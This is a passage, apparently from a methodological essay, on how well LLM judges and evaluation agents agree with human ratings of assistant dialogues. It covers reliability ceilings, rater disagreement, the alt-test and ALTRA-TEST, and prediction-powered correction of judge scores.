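The ceiling is still useful for interpreting IQA-EVAL's results on human dialogues, assuming each pair of scores represented one worker. For helpfulness, GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.306 and Claude's of 0.287 would be less than half of a ceiling of 0.7. Both are below even a ceiling of 0.41, so error in the workers' ratings can't fully explain them, unless GPT-3.5's result was also low by chance (its margin of error just reaches 0.41). Error in the LLM judges' scores could account for some of the remaining gap.

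*SimulatorArena* comes closer to having repeated ratings. Its workers chose their own topics and maths problems, and some happened to choose the same one and get the same assistant. The table shows how often two such workers gave different ratings.

| Rating | Pairs of workers | Gave different ratings | Differed by more than one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing, conversation | 186 | 78.5% | 41.9% |
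| Document writing, finished document | 186 | 74.2% | 42.5% |
| Maths tutoring, conversation | 34 | 85.3% | 55.9% |

These workers held different dialogues, so the table doesn't show how often people disagree about the same dialogue. In 35.3 percent of the tutoring pairs, one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't, which is a good reason for them to rate the tutor differently. On a ten-point scale, even quite consistent raters will often differ by a point.

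An evaluation agent has no access to the worker's conversation, so differences between two workers' conversations with the same assistant limit its correlation with human ratings, just as rating errors do. An LLM judge that reads the worker's dialogue can account for some of those differences, so its maximum possible correlation is higher than the agent's.

Some of the disagreement arises because some people generally rate more strictly than others. *SimulatorArena* reduces this by rescaling each worker's ratings using that worker's average and spread before calculating correlations. HALIE's data don't allow this, because each worker gave only one rating per quality.

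### Items on which people agree

If human error were the only limit on a good judge, its correlation should be close to 1 on items where people agree. Elangovan and colleagues tested this by grouping items according to how many people gave the same answer. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge.

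| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But on the items with unanimous labels, where human disagreement can't explain a lower score, its agreement with people is only 0.83. People score 1.00 in that row because the researchers selected those items for their unanimity.

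The judge's apparent advantage on disputed items is equally misleading. When two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is zero, so a random third label can't agree with them any less. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that when enough items are disputed, random labels can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

The results for SummEval's ratings are less uniform. For relevance, the Mistral judge's Spearman correlation was 0.71 when all three experts agreed and 0.42 when they agreed least, which is consistent with attenuation. For coherence, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.57, so disagreement among the experts seems to have mattered little. Three people can agree by chance, so the highest achievable correlation is below 1 even for unanimous items. But people agree most often on the highest and lowest ratings, which should make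 unanimous items easier to tell apart. The correlations of 0.71 and 0.62 on these items therefore suggest that the judge's scores don't reflect some of the differences the experts saw.

Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that groups items by their median human rating and compares the spread of all human ratings in each group with the spread of the judge's. This avoids reducing people's ratings to a single correct answer. The Mistral judge never gave a summary a 1 for coherence and almost never gave a 5, although more than 24 percent of the summaries had a median human rating of 5. Its correlation of 0.56 did not reveal this difference.

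### Raters who agree about something else

High reliability shows only that raters agree with each other, possibly about something other than the quality they were supposed to rate. Narayanan demonstrates this with SummEval, which has ratings from five crowdworkers as well as the three experts. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Both groups of raters received the same instructions and rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

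| Comparison | Correlation, lowest to highest of the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge with the crowdworkers' average | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts' average with the crowdworkers' average | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the average of the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

Random error in the crowdworkers' ratings can't explain their low correlations with the judge's. The reliability of the crowdworkers' average rating was between 0.82 and 0.83 for every quality, so the highest correlation the judge could be expected to reach was about 0.91. Correcting for this unreliability raises the judge's fluency correlation only from 0.028 to 0.031.

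The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan also tested smaller versions of the model, down to 0.5 billion parameters. From the smallest version to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

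The two groups' ratings also varied for different reasons. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variance in the experts' averages. It accounted for only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers' averages, no more than chance would produce, so their ratings were useless for comparing systems, however consistent they were. The article being summarized accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the crowdworkers' variance, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

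Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to features shared by all 16 summaries of an article. But article and system together explain less than a fifth of the variance, so with a reliability of 0.83, most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must have concerned individual summaries. SummEval's files may instead attach the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. This would preserve the crowdworkers' agreement with each other but destroy their agreement with everyone else. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each group, which such an error wouldn't change. Either way, the reliability did not reveal that the ratings were unsuitable.

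The experts' agreement may also overstate their reliability. They rated the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's scores from the first. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of that increase may come from experts correcting their mistakes, but some may come from experts deferring to each other, and reliability formulas assume that raters work independently.

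### More than one reasonable rating

Some disagreement arises because the rating question allows more than one reasonable answer. A worker rating the fluency of a clumsy but clear answer might consider both a 2 and a 4 reasonable and have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from random error because the rater would accept either rating on reflection.

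When raters must pick one label, their choices don't show whether they would also accept another. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call an answer fluent and 40 call it not fluent. All 40 might reject "fluent", or half of them might find both labels defensible, in which case 80 people would accept "fluent". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

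This affects the choice of a judge, because judges resolve such cases differently from each other and presumably from people. On SummEval's fluency ratings, the researchers estimated that a judge that had chosen "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" 10 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In one comparison, the judge that agreed most with people's forced choices misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did.

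Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one selected by their method, which lets raters mark every option they find reasonable. They had no such human ratings for these tasks, so they simulated them from forced choices under a range of assumptions. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be, but not how large it usually is. Where forced choices already exist, they recommend collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their simulations, having both for 100 items worked almost as well as having both for the whole dataset.

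### Telling noisy ratings from a poor judge

A moderate correlation can therefore mean either that a good judge is being compared with noisy ratings or that the judge misses something people agree on. The results for different qualities often fit both explanations. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges correlated better with people on the qualities where people agreed more with each other, including helpfulness. This could be because those ratings contained less random error, or because those qualities are easier for both people and models to judge. In the studies of hostile users and therapy conversations, human agreement was fairly high even on qualities where the judges did badly, so the problem was probably with the judges.

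A low correlation between an LLM judge and human ratings can come from a weak judge or from disagreement among the raters, which limits how high the correlation can go. Telling these apart requires several independent ratings of the same dialogues, published individually instead of as averages. If a judge's correlation is 0.45 and the limit is 0.5, a better judge would gain almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on more raters. If the limit is 0.9, either the judge is weak or the raters share a view of quality that its prompt doesn't describe.

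A second group of raters would show whether other people share the first group's view, but few datasets include one. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to compare two groups item by item. A simpler check is to measure how much of the variance in the human ratings comes from the systems being compared. HALIE passes this check because the choice of assistant accounts for about 17 percent of the variance in workers' helpfulness ratings.

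A worker's first-person rating may depend partly on things the worker knew that are not in the transcript. HALIE's dialogues are public, so to test how well people can predict these ratings from the text alone, five readers could read each worker's quiz and predict the helpfulness rating the worker gave. If the average of their predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at only 0.3, GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.306 would be about as good as people can do from the text. If the readers reached 0.6, the transcripts would have to contain evidence of the workers' opinions that GPT-3.5 did not use.

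## When an automatic score can replace a human rating

The argument for replacing human ratings with automatic scores has four premises:

1. The automatic scores have a high correlation with human ratings.
2. A correlation that high makes the scores interchangeable for the purpose at hand.
3. The correlation carries over to new assistants and new questions.
4. The saving is worth the error that remains.

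IQA-EVAL reports correlations with human ratings of about 0.6 with the default prompt and up to 0.787 with a persona. It estimates that having people evaluate five newer assistants on 1,000 questions would cost $5,000. The paper doesn't break down this estimate, but HALIE's rates give the same total. HALIE paid $5 for a quiz with about five assisted questions, or about $1 per conversation, and testing five assistants on 1,000 questions takes 5,000 conversations.

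The best argument for replacing human ratings is that a developer who changes an assistant every week can't recruit 1,000 workers each time, so the realistic alternative to an automatic score is often no score. Li and colleagues report that their ranking of the newer assistants by accuracy resembles that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The order is the same on AmbigQA, and on HotpotQA only GPT-3.5 and Claude change places. But accuracy is measured against an answer key, so the match doesn't support the agent's helpfulness scores.

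### Whether 0.6 is high

Statisticians have no agreed standard for a high correlation. In psychology, the best-known convention is Jacob Cohen's, in which 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. On that scale 0.6 is large and 0.28 to 0.42 is roughly medium, much as Li and colleagues describe them. Guides to medical statistics often use stricter thresholds, with 0.6 counted as moderate and only about 0.7 and above as strong.

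Cohen's labels suit correlations between different things, such as a personality trait and success at work, where 0.5 would be impressive. A score meant to replace a rating should correlate with it much more strongly than that. The table shows how much we can infer about a human rating from four of IQA-EVAL's correlations.

| Correlation | Source | Shared variance | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
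| 0.31 | GPT-3.5 on human dialogues, helpfulness | 9% | 95% |
| 0.42 | GPT-3.5 on human dialogues, fluency | 18% | 91% |
| 0.65 | GPT-4 on its own dialogues, helpfulness | 43% | 76% |
| 0.79 | GPT-3.5 with the Expert persona, fluency | 62% | 62% |

Shared variance is $r^2$. The last column, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, is the typical error in predicting the human rating from the automatic score with a straight line, divided by the typical error from always guessing the average human rating. Using the automatic score reduces the error by only 5 percent when $r$ is 0.31 and by only 38 percent when $r$ is 0.79.

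### Accurate judges that give wrong answers

A judge can agree with the correct labels most of the time and still rank models in exactly the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this happens when every evaluated model is better than the judge in a particular way.

A judge without an answer key can score the better model lower, because it marks correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Suppose the judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and it is right on 80. Model A is right on the same 80 and 10 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 5 more. The judge marks A wrong on those 10 questions and B wrong on those 5. It marks both models' wrong answers as right because they match its own, so A scores 90 and B scores 95.

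IQA-EVAL's judge had an answer key, which should prevent this failure if the judge uses the key. More generally, though, the same study shows that if a judge agrees with the true scores on 85 percent of items, its average can still be off by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. A correct ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and the best models usually differ by only a few.

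High agreement can even increase the risk of a false finding. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with no real difference and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores falsely detected one. For Likert ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers commonly call "almost perfect". For continuous scores, the risk kept rising with Pearson's *r*.

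A noisy judge that slightly favours one assistant will often show no significant difference between assistants, because the noise hides the bias. When the judge becomes more precise, its scores correlate better with human ratings, but the bias also becomes easier to detect and appears in the test as a difference in quality.

### The alternative annotator test

People don't match each other perfectly either, so a fixed threshold for *r* can't settle whether an LLM judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the judge with one more human rater. Their test, the alt-test for short, works as follows:

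1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the judge rates them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how far the judge's score and that person's score are from the remaining people's.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
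4. A significance test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people rate an item 5, 4 and 4, and the judge rates it 4. If we set aside the first person's rating, the judge matches the other two people and the first person is a point away from them, so the judge wins. If we set aside the second person's rating instead, the judge and that person tie because they gave the same score.

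The recommended allowance is 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. This choice can decide the result. For example, if the judge is at least as close as each of three people on 70 of 100 items, and each person is at least as close as the judge on 75, the judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. In the study's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The result therefore depends partly on the developer's judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a lower price, although the developer must state that judgment as a number.

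Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. On the four datasets with numerical ratings, *r* alone was a poor predictor of whether a model passed.

| Items rated | People with each other (r) | Model | Model with people (r) | Share of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for language models | 0.41 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 92% |
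| Restaurant reviews | 0.67 | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 90% |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | Gemini-Pro | 0.73 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.74 | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.46 was high enough to replace a human rating for the prompts, where people agreed little with each other, but 0.67 was too low for the skin lesions. Whether IQA-EVAL's 0.652 is high enough therefore depends on how well workers would agree with each other, which we can't tell from HALIE.

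MT-Bench, the only dataset that no model passed, is also the closest to IQA-EVAL's task. Its experts read two models' conversations with a user and choose the better one. MT-Bench is a weak test, though, because each expert judged only 82 items on average and most items had only two ratings, so even a good LLM judge might have failed.

Most models failed the test on the fluency of news summaries, but near-perfect fluency scores could also make the test too easy. For the factual consistency of the same summaries, the experts' majority rating was 5 on 89 percent of items, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge that always answered 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare ratings. Anyone testing a judge on the fluency of current assistants would probably need this correction.

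### A test without shared raters

The alt-test requires each person to rate many of the same items as the others. This requirement can be hard to meet because crowdworkers often do only a few tasks, and published datasets may not record who gave which rating. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it by comparing whole panels of ratings.

Their test draws three human ratings for each item, then makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three. It calculates agreement within the human panels, $R_h$, and within the mixed panels, $R_m$, using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least about 95 percent of resamples,

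$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

The added term allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. The mixed panels' disagreement may then rise to 0.44, so their agreement may fall to 0.56. The judge passes only if the mixed panels' agreement exceeds that limit by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated raters whose true accuracy they knew. With 200 items, it accepted 98 percent of judges that were better than the human raters and fewer than 5 percent of those that were worse. With 100 items, it still accepted 88 percent of the better ones.

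They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting method, and in 95 with each model's best method. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating persuasiveness, where agreement was 0.31 among people and between 0.01 and 0.18 in the mixed panels.

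Both tests show only that a judge can take the place of one rater. Replacing all of HALIE's workers with one model is much riskier, because a judge that overrates wordy answers will do so in every dialogue. Using many judges may not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when judges make the same errors, a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes.

### Ratings from the person who held the dialogue

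Neither test can be applied to HALIE's first-person ratings in their current form, because each quiz has only one rating per quality and even the newer test needs at least three ratings per item.

Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for studies with only one expert, which a researcher could adapt by treating the worker's own rating as the standard and asking outside readers to match it from the transcript. The test would be whether the judge comes as close to the worker's rating as the readers do. A judge that passed could replace the readers, but not necessarily the worker, since the readers and the judge might both miss whatever made the worker happy or annoyed. Careless readers would also make the test easy to pass.

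The test by Omar and colleagues suits an evaluation agent better, provided each item is a quiz question paired with a particular assistant instead of a dialogue. Several workers would each discuss the question with the assistant and rate that one exchange. The agent would do the same, and its rating would replace one of theirs. Three assistants and 30 questions would give 90 items, close to the recommended number. HALIE can't supply the data because its workers rated whole quizzes.

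A new study of this kind might find too little agreement among people to use the test by Omar and colleagues. They recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. In HALIE, the choice of assistant accounts for about 17 percent of the variance in helpfulness, so agreement between two workers with the same assistant would be about 0.17. Agreement might rise above 0.2 if they also had the same question, but it could easily be lower in a study of several current assistants of similar quality.

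### New assistants and new questions

IQA-EVAL's correlations with human ratings come from conversations about multiple-choice questions with three assistants from 2022. Li and colleagues list the restriction to multiple choice as a limitation, but they also applied the agent to questions without answer options and to much stronger assistants. They had no human ratings of those conversations, so they couldn't check whether the correlation holds there.

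Evidence from other tasks suggests caution. In the skin-lesion data, every model passed the alt-test on colour features but struggled with shape, even though the images and raters were the same. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately and reporting how many domains the judge passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the newer models, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, but a developer could not have predicted which four it would fail.

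A judge may also match raters overall but not those from some of the groups an assistant serves. In one of the 20 datasets, people from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Supporters of replacement can fairly answer that developers need not repeat the full validation for every small update. A sample of about 100 items is enough for either test. A new sample seems necessary mainly when the type of question or the users change, or when the assistant becomes much better than those in the original sample. Dorner's reversed ranking is a reason to include improvement, since developers might otherwise worry only about assistants that get worse.

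### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

A developer can also replace only some of the human ratings. In prediction-powered inference, an LLM judge scores every dialogue and people rate a random sample. The developer then uses these ratings to correct the judge's average score, rather than its individual scores as in recalibration.

Let $x_i$ be the human rating of dialogue $i$ and $y_i$ the judge's score. If $n$ dialogues have both and another $N$ have only the judge's score, the corrected average is

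$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)$$

Suppose the judge gives an average score of 3.2 to 900 dialogues that people haven't rated. On another 100 dialogues that people have rated, the human ratings average 0.9 higher than the judge's. Adding this difference to 3.2 gives a corrected estimate of 4.1. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is very harsh, because the difference measures that harshness.

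The estimate is right on average but may still be imprecise, because the error in its second term depends on the variance of $x_i - y_i$. If the human and judge scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the difference has a variance of $2(1-r)\sigma^2$, which is larger than $\sigma^2$ whenever *r* is below 0.5. At *r* = 0.31 it is 38 percent larger, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the human ratings.

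The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight in both terms, with a smaller weight for a less informative judge. With the best weight, as Dorner and colleagues show, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the human ratings. Averaging the $n$ human ratings alone gives $\sigma_x^2/n$, so the bracket is the gain from using the judge. If judge scores are free and $N$ is very large, the bracket becomes $1-r^2$, which is also the share of human ratings a study still needs to reach the same precision.

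| Correlation | Human ratings still needed | What 100 ratings are worth, with 900 more dialogues scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 91% | 109 |
| 0.42 | 82% | 119 |
| 0.65 | 57% | 162 |
| 0.79 | 38% | 226 |

Only the first two rows apply to IQA-EVAL, because the correction subtracts the judge's score from a person's rating of the same dialogue, and people rated only the human dialogues. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.79 compare ratings of different conversations, so they don't show how well the correction would work. A correlation of 0.31 would save about $470 of the estimated $5,000.

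Even that saving is probably an overestimate, because IQA-EVAL's correlations for human dialogues seem to pool all three assistants. A developer who wants the average rating for one assistant needs the correlation among dialogues with that assistant. The hypothetical judge that scores a dialogue only by which assistant took part has a pooled correlation of about 0.41, but it would save this developer no human ratings because it gives every dialogue with the same assistant the same score.

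A first-person rating costs almost nothing extra once a worker has held the dialogues, so there is little point in having a judge supply it. HALIE paid its workers for 15 minutes of answering questions, and the final survey took little of that time. The method makes more sense for a company with thousands of stored conversations from real users, most of whom never gave a rating. The company would have to ask a random sample of those users for ratings. Relying on volunteers could make the correction wrong, because delighted or angry users may be more likely to respond.

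Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4, which made each human rating worth 1.57 ratings on average in simulations with 1,000 items. When $r^2$ was 0.2, that figure could be as low as 1.06, and Arawjo advises dropping or improving the judge if $r^2$ is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.45, and both of GPT-3.5's correlations on human dialogues are below 0.45. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each assistant and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same ratings later used for the correction.

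Frequent agreement with people can make a judge seem to save more human ratings than it does. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared a judge's choices with about 55,000 human choices between two models' answers. The judge agreed with 68 percent of them, but the correlation was only 0.18, so using the judge would save about 3 percent of the human ratings.

### How much a better judge could save

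Dorner and colleagues also prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many dialogues the judge scores.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 marking errors. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also marks 10 correct answers as wrong, so half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually correct. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the developer still needs 56 percent of the human labels. The saving would be smaller if the judge missed some of the wrong answers.

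In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply directly to helpfulness, because a user's opinion has no right answer, so a judge can't be more accurate about it than the assistant being rated. The savings could be larger when a more capable judge rates much weaker assistants, but those are seldom the ones a developer most wants to evaluate.

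*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using the remaining human ratings more efficiently by collecting more of them for the kinds of item where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. For a quiz assistant, that might mean asking more people to rate its confident but false answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the correction to rankings of models and concludes that reliable results require developers to keep collecting human feedback, since even a very accurate judge can't reproduce individual preferences perfectly.

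The size of the saving also depends on the comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two assistants at the 5 percent level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

workers for each assistant, where $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances of their ratings. With HALIE's estimated variances for helpfulness, showing that TextDavinci is better than Davinci takes about 13 workers each, or $130 in total. Showing that TextBabbage is better than Davinci takes about 204 each, or $2,040. Human ratings are therefore cheap when two assistants are far apart, which is also when an automatic score is most likely to be right. They are expensive for close comparisons, where a small bias in the judge can reverse the result.

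### Uses for each level of correlation

The next table shows what the four correlations mean in practice. For the middle columns, we assume that both sets of scores are normally distributed, which is only roughly true of ratings from 1 to 5. For the last column, we assume that the correlation holds among dialogues with the same assistant, and that the judge doesn't favour either assistant more than users do.

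| Correlation | Pairs of dialogues the judge puts in the user's order | Dialogues flagged as the worst tenth that users also put there | Judge scores needed to match one human rating when comparing assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 60% | 22% | 10.7 |
| 0.42 | 64% | 28% | 5.6 |
| 0.65 | 73% | 43% | 2.4 |
| 0.79 | 79% | 55% | 1.6 |

An LLM judge can help with screening even when its scores have a correlation of only 0.31 with human ratings. A developer who can read only 100 of 1,000 dialogues will find about 22 of the worst 100 by reading those the judge scores lowest, compared with about 10 by picking at random. Wrongly flagged dialogues do little harm because a person reads every one. But the judge would miss the other 78 or so, so the developer couldn't conclude that the unflagged dialogues were fine.

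A judge whose correlation with human ratings is 0.31 or 0.42 can rank assistants that differ widely in quality if it scores enough dialogues. Averaging removes much of its random error, and some bias need not change the ranking when the gap is as large as the one between TextDavinci and Davinci. This is useful during development for discarding versions that have clearly become worse. An evaluation agent can do the same with simulated dialogues if its queries expose the faults users would encounter.

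When two assistants are close in quality, even a judge with a correlation of 0.79 can't replace human ratings. More dialogues reduce the judge's random error but not its bias toward one assistant's style, and the developer can't tell from *r* whether that bias is larger than the real difference between the assistants. The developer still needs human ratings of both assistants, but can use the judge to reduce how many. In the comparison of TextBabbage with Davinci, a judge with a correlation of 0.65 on human dialogues with each assistant would cut the number of workers needed per assistant from 204 to about 117. With a correlation of 0.31, the study would still need about 185.

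Claims about what users think of an assistant, such as an average helpfulness of 4.6, need ratings from a random sample of those users, however closely an automatic judge's scores correlate with theirs. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 30 users give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.36 points. Adding the judge's scores for an unlimited number of dialogues would narrow the margin to 0.34 points at a correlation of 0.31, and to 0.27 at 0.65.
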